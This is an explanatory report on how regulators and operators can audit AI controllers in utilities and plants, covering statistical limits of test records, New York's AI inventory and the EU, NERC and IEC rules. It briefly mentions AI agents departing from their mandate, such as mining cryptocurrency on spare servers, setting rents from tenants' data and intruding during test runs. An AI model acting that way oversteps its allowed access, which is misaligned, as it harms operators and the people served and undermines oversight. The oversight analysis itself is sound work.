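| 8,760 hours (1 year) | One per 2,920 hours | 3 |
| 300,000 hours (34 years) | One per 100,000 hours | 0.09 |
| 3 million hours (342 years) | One per million hours | 0.009 |

Most broken limits aren't dangerous, but the same arithmetic applies to dangerous failures, for which engineers set much stricter targets. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, defines four levels of reliability. At the second lowest, a safety function that operates continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. An operator relying only on its operating record would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure to support that figure. If one occurred, the requirement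 would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

Running 342 plants for a year would also give three million hours, but only if every plant had the same controller and faced similar conditions. Several of the calculation's assumptions are often false.

The test hours have to represent the conditions the AI will later operate in. Yokogawa's first test ran from mid-January to late February, so its 840 hours are evidence only about winter. They also aren't 840 independent trials, because the weather and the state of the equipment change slowly, and a week of steady cold is closer to one trial than to 168.

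The bound also holds only if the monitoring detects every violation. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles, and 840 apparently clean hours can't rule out a rate of one violation per 140 hours. The operator must also report the whole record, because an operator that restarts the count after each failure will eventually get 840 clean hours from a controller that fails every 280 hours on average.

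Drift undermines the assumption that the rate stays constant. If engineers retrain the controller every night, today's version has run for at most 24 hours, and even 24 hours without a violation can't exclude a rate of one every eight hours. The auditor can count earlier versions' hours only with evidence that the versions behave alike, such as results from running them all on the same days of recorded data. Likewise, if staff move the hottest servers or managers widen a limit, the old record describes conditions that no longer exist.

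The rule of three is even less useful for purpose restrictions. It needs a count of violations, which the purpose-based audit test can't reliably supply, because the test can sometimes prove that an AI departed from its purpose but can't prove that it kept to it. The period observed must also include opportunities for the AI to misbehave. If the AI would serve the trading desk only on days when the desk has sold a demand reduction, a month without a sale provides no evidence that it keeps to its purpose.

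### What utilities and regulators know now

Few utilities seem ready for such an audit. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, cites an expert who believes that most utilities could not establish afterwards what information an AI had used, what it had done and why. Wilden also reports that unauditable AI outputs are holding back wider use. The expert's view is one person's judgment, but a broader survey also found gaps in oversight. According to Utility Dive's collection, the security firm Netwrix surveyed 1,889 organizations in 60 industries and found that about three-quarters weren't fully overseeing what their AI accounts did, while 41% let AI agents access sensitive data and perform vital tasks. Netwrix works in identity security, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

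Outsiders often know even less. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, plans to use AI agents that carry out multi-step processes on their own, but it declined to tell Utility Dive which processes it would automate.

New York's regulator is starting by finding out which AI systems its utilities have. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that on September 17, 2026, the state began auditing how gas, water and electric utilities use AI. The Public Service Commission ordered them to list all their AI uses and disclose their policies and procedures, which it will compare with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and specify the type of model. The first reports were due within 60 days,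 around mid-November.

The inventory should be valuable because the commission acknowledged that it didn't know how widely utilities use AI. Its order gives examples of AI use, including predicting outages and finding spare grid capacity for large customers. But an inventory covers systems and policies, not conduct. A utility could describe its AI accurately and file an excellent logging policy, and the commission still wouldn't know whether anyone follows it.

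Later reports could be more informative than the first. If the commission asked for each system's purpose, permitted actions and latest change, it could compare the answers every six months. If an AI was listed as an adviser in November and was issuing commands by May, it would have gained authority, and the commission could ask who approved the change. This would reveal one of the slower kinds of mandate drift without the commission having to inspect plant data.

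### What do the rules require?

Four sets of rules or guidance apply to AI in infrastructure. They differ in whether they require a stated purpose, evidence that the AI keeps to it, and new approval when something changes.

| Rules | Stated purpose? | Evidence of staying within it? | Fresh approval after a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine agencies' guidance (voluntary) | Recommends a business case with goals | Recommends logs, audits and performance thresholds | No, but recommends repeated testing |
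| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Yes | Logs and evidence of safety and performance, but not of serving only that purpose | A new assessment after a substantial change, usually by the provider |
| North American grid standards | No | Evidence about grid limits and security controls | The owner must authorize changes to important control systems |
| Functional-safety standards | Yes, for each safety function | Yes, for each safety function | Renewed analysis, checks and authorization |

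#### The nine agencies' guidance

The nine agencies, which include CISA, are from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain, and they published their guidance on December 3, 2025. They warn against using language models in safety decisions because the models can give operators plausible but false information. For AI in general, they recommend keeping timestamped records of inputs and outputs, and setting thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation. They also want contracts to require vendors to disclose AI features and let operators turn them off.

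One of the agencies' examples comes close to an operational mandate. A fictional company wants an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and sets targets such as 25% less downtime. It also limits data collection to 80% of the network's bandwidth. But nothing in the example restricts the AI to predicting failures. The agencies also acknowledge that a robust audit trail of an AI's decisions may be difficult to produce, even where regulators require one.

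#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a purpose restriction. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state the system's intended purpose, and users must follow the provider's instructions. High-risk systems must also log events automatically. The Act allows fully automated operation, but people must be able to oversee the system, and some systems will need built-in constraints that the system itself can't override.

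These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* that a July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure. The duties will apply to AI safety components in regulated products from August 2, 2028. AI built into machinery will mostly follow the EU's machinery rules instead. Models already on the market before the deadline don't have to meet the duties unless their design changes significantly.

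The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to a recital, or explanatory passage, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. An AI meant solely to optimize performance doesn't qualify, so the high-risk rules probably wouldn't cover a cooling AI sold to save energy. Cooley describes a narrower exemption, for products whose failure poses no health or safety risk. On that reading, the rules might still cover an energy-saving AI that cools a hospital.

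The provider's stated purpose therefore helps decide whether the Act's strictest duties apply. If operators come to rely on an energy-saving AI to keep equipment safe, its role has changed, but the provider's description may not have. HSE's rule for British plants avoids this problem because it depends on how rarely the operator expects the controller to fail, whatever the vendor calls the controller.

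The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But for AI in critical infrastructure, the provider normally carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider described in the first assessment don't require another one. A controller that engineers retrain every day could therefore operate for years under a single assessment.

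#### Grid reliability standards

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, regulates an AI mostly through the people and computers around it. Its standards require grid operators to keep the grid within operating limits and to staff control-room desks with certified operators. Owners of important control systems must log security events on them, and authorize and document changes to their software.

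An auditor can use these records to find out who approved a new model. They are less useful for checking whether it behaves differently from the old one, because the rules on software changes mainly concern cybersecurity. The security standards also focus on equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An AI that reviews the next day's outages overnight could fall outside them, even if its advice influences which lines are in service.

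#### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61508 and its counterpart for process plants, IEC 61511, require a written specification of what each safety function must do, when it must act and how reliable it must be. Engineers must analyze the effects of a change before making it and repeat the relevant checks afterwards. These standards are the most complete of the four approaches, but they cover a conventional trip much better than an AI that optimizes a plant. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software above the lowest of its four safety integrity levels.

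Newer documents address AI more directly. Sharma and Pursiainen describe ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that discusses using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. ISO/IEC TS 8200, also from 2024, covers whether people can observe and take control of an AI system, and how the system reacts to uncertainty. Both focus more on safety and control than on what the AI uses its resources for.

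### Are existing safety rules enough?

For physical danger, there is a strong case that they are, because an operator with a separate safety system doesn't have to prove that the AI is safe. Suppose an AI sends a dangerous command once per 280 hours, the worst rate consistent with 840 clean hours, and an independent trip fails to stop one such command in 1,000. A dangerous failure then occurs about once per 280,000 hours. To reduce that to one per million hours, the trip could miss no more than about one command in 3,600. Engineers can support a figure like this for simple parts with tests and known failure rates, but they have no comparable method for a neural network.

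In this example, the trip would have to act 31 times a year, far more often than engineers expect of many trips. But the operator would notice a shutdown every 12 days and would probably remove the AI. Relying on existing rules also avoids duplication, which is partly why the EU moved AI in machinery back under its machinery rules. The nine agencies recommend testing an AI's effects on safety as an owner would for any other new plant equipment.

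The case against relying on these safety rules is that they miss the many departures from a mandate that aren't dangerous. No safety trip activates when an agent mines cryptocurrency on a spare server or uses tenants' job schedules to set their rents. The rules also give the operator little reason to keep the records that would expose such activity. After OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure, Anthropic found its own models' intrusions by searching stored test runs, which it could not have done if it had kept only records of safety alarms.

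Procedures for approving changes may also miss changes to an AI. The US safety rule for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals requires a review before most changes, but it exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the original design specification. A retrained controller with the same inputs and outputs could qualify, even if it runs the plant quite differently. The vendor of a hosted language model may also change the model without anyone at the plant doing anything.

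The existing rules are therefore close to sufficient for a fixed-interface controller that works under an independent safety system. They mainly need to add a requirement to test each retrained version before use. For an agent with credentials, the rules would also need to require a written purpose, a list of the resources it may use, a log whose hashes are held by someone outside the company, and notice to the regulator whenever the agent's model, tools or authority changes. New York's commission could ask for most of this information in the reports utilities already have to file.
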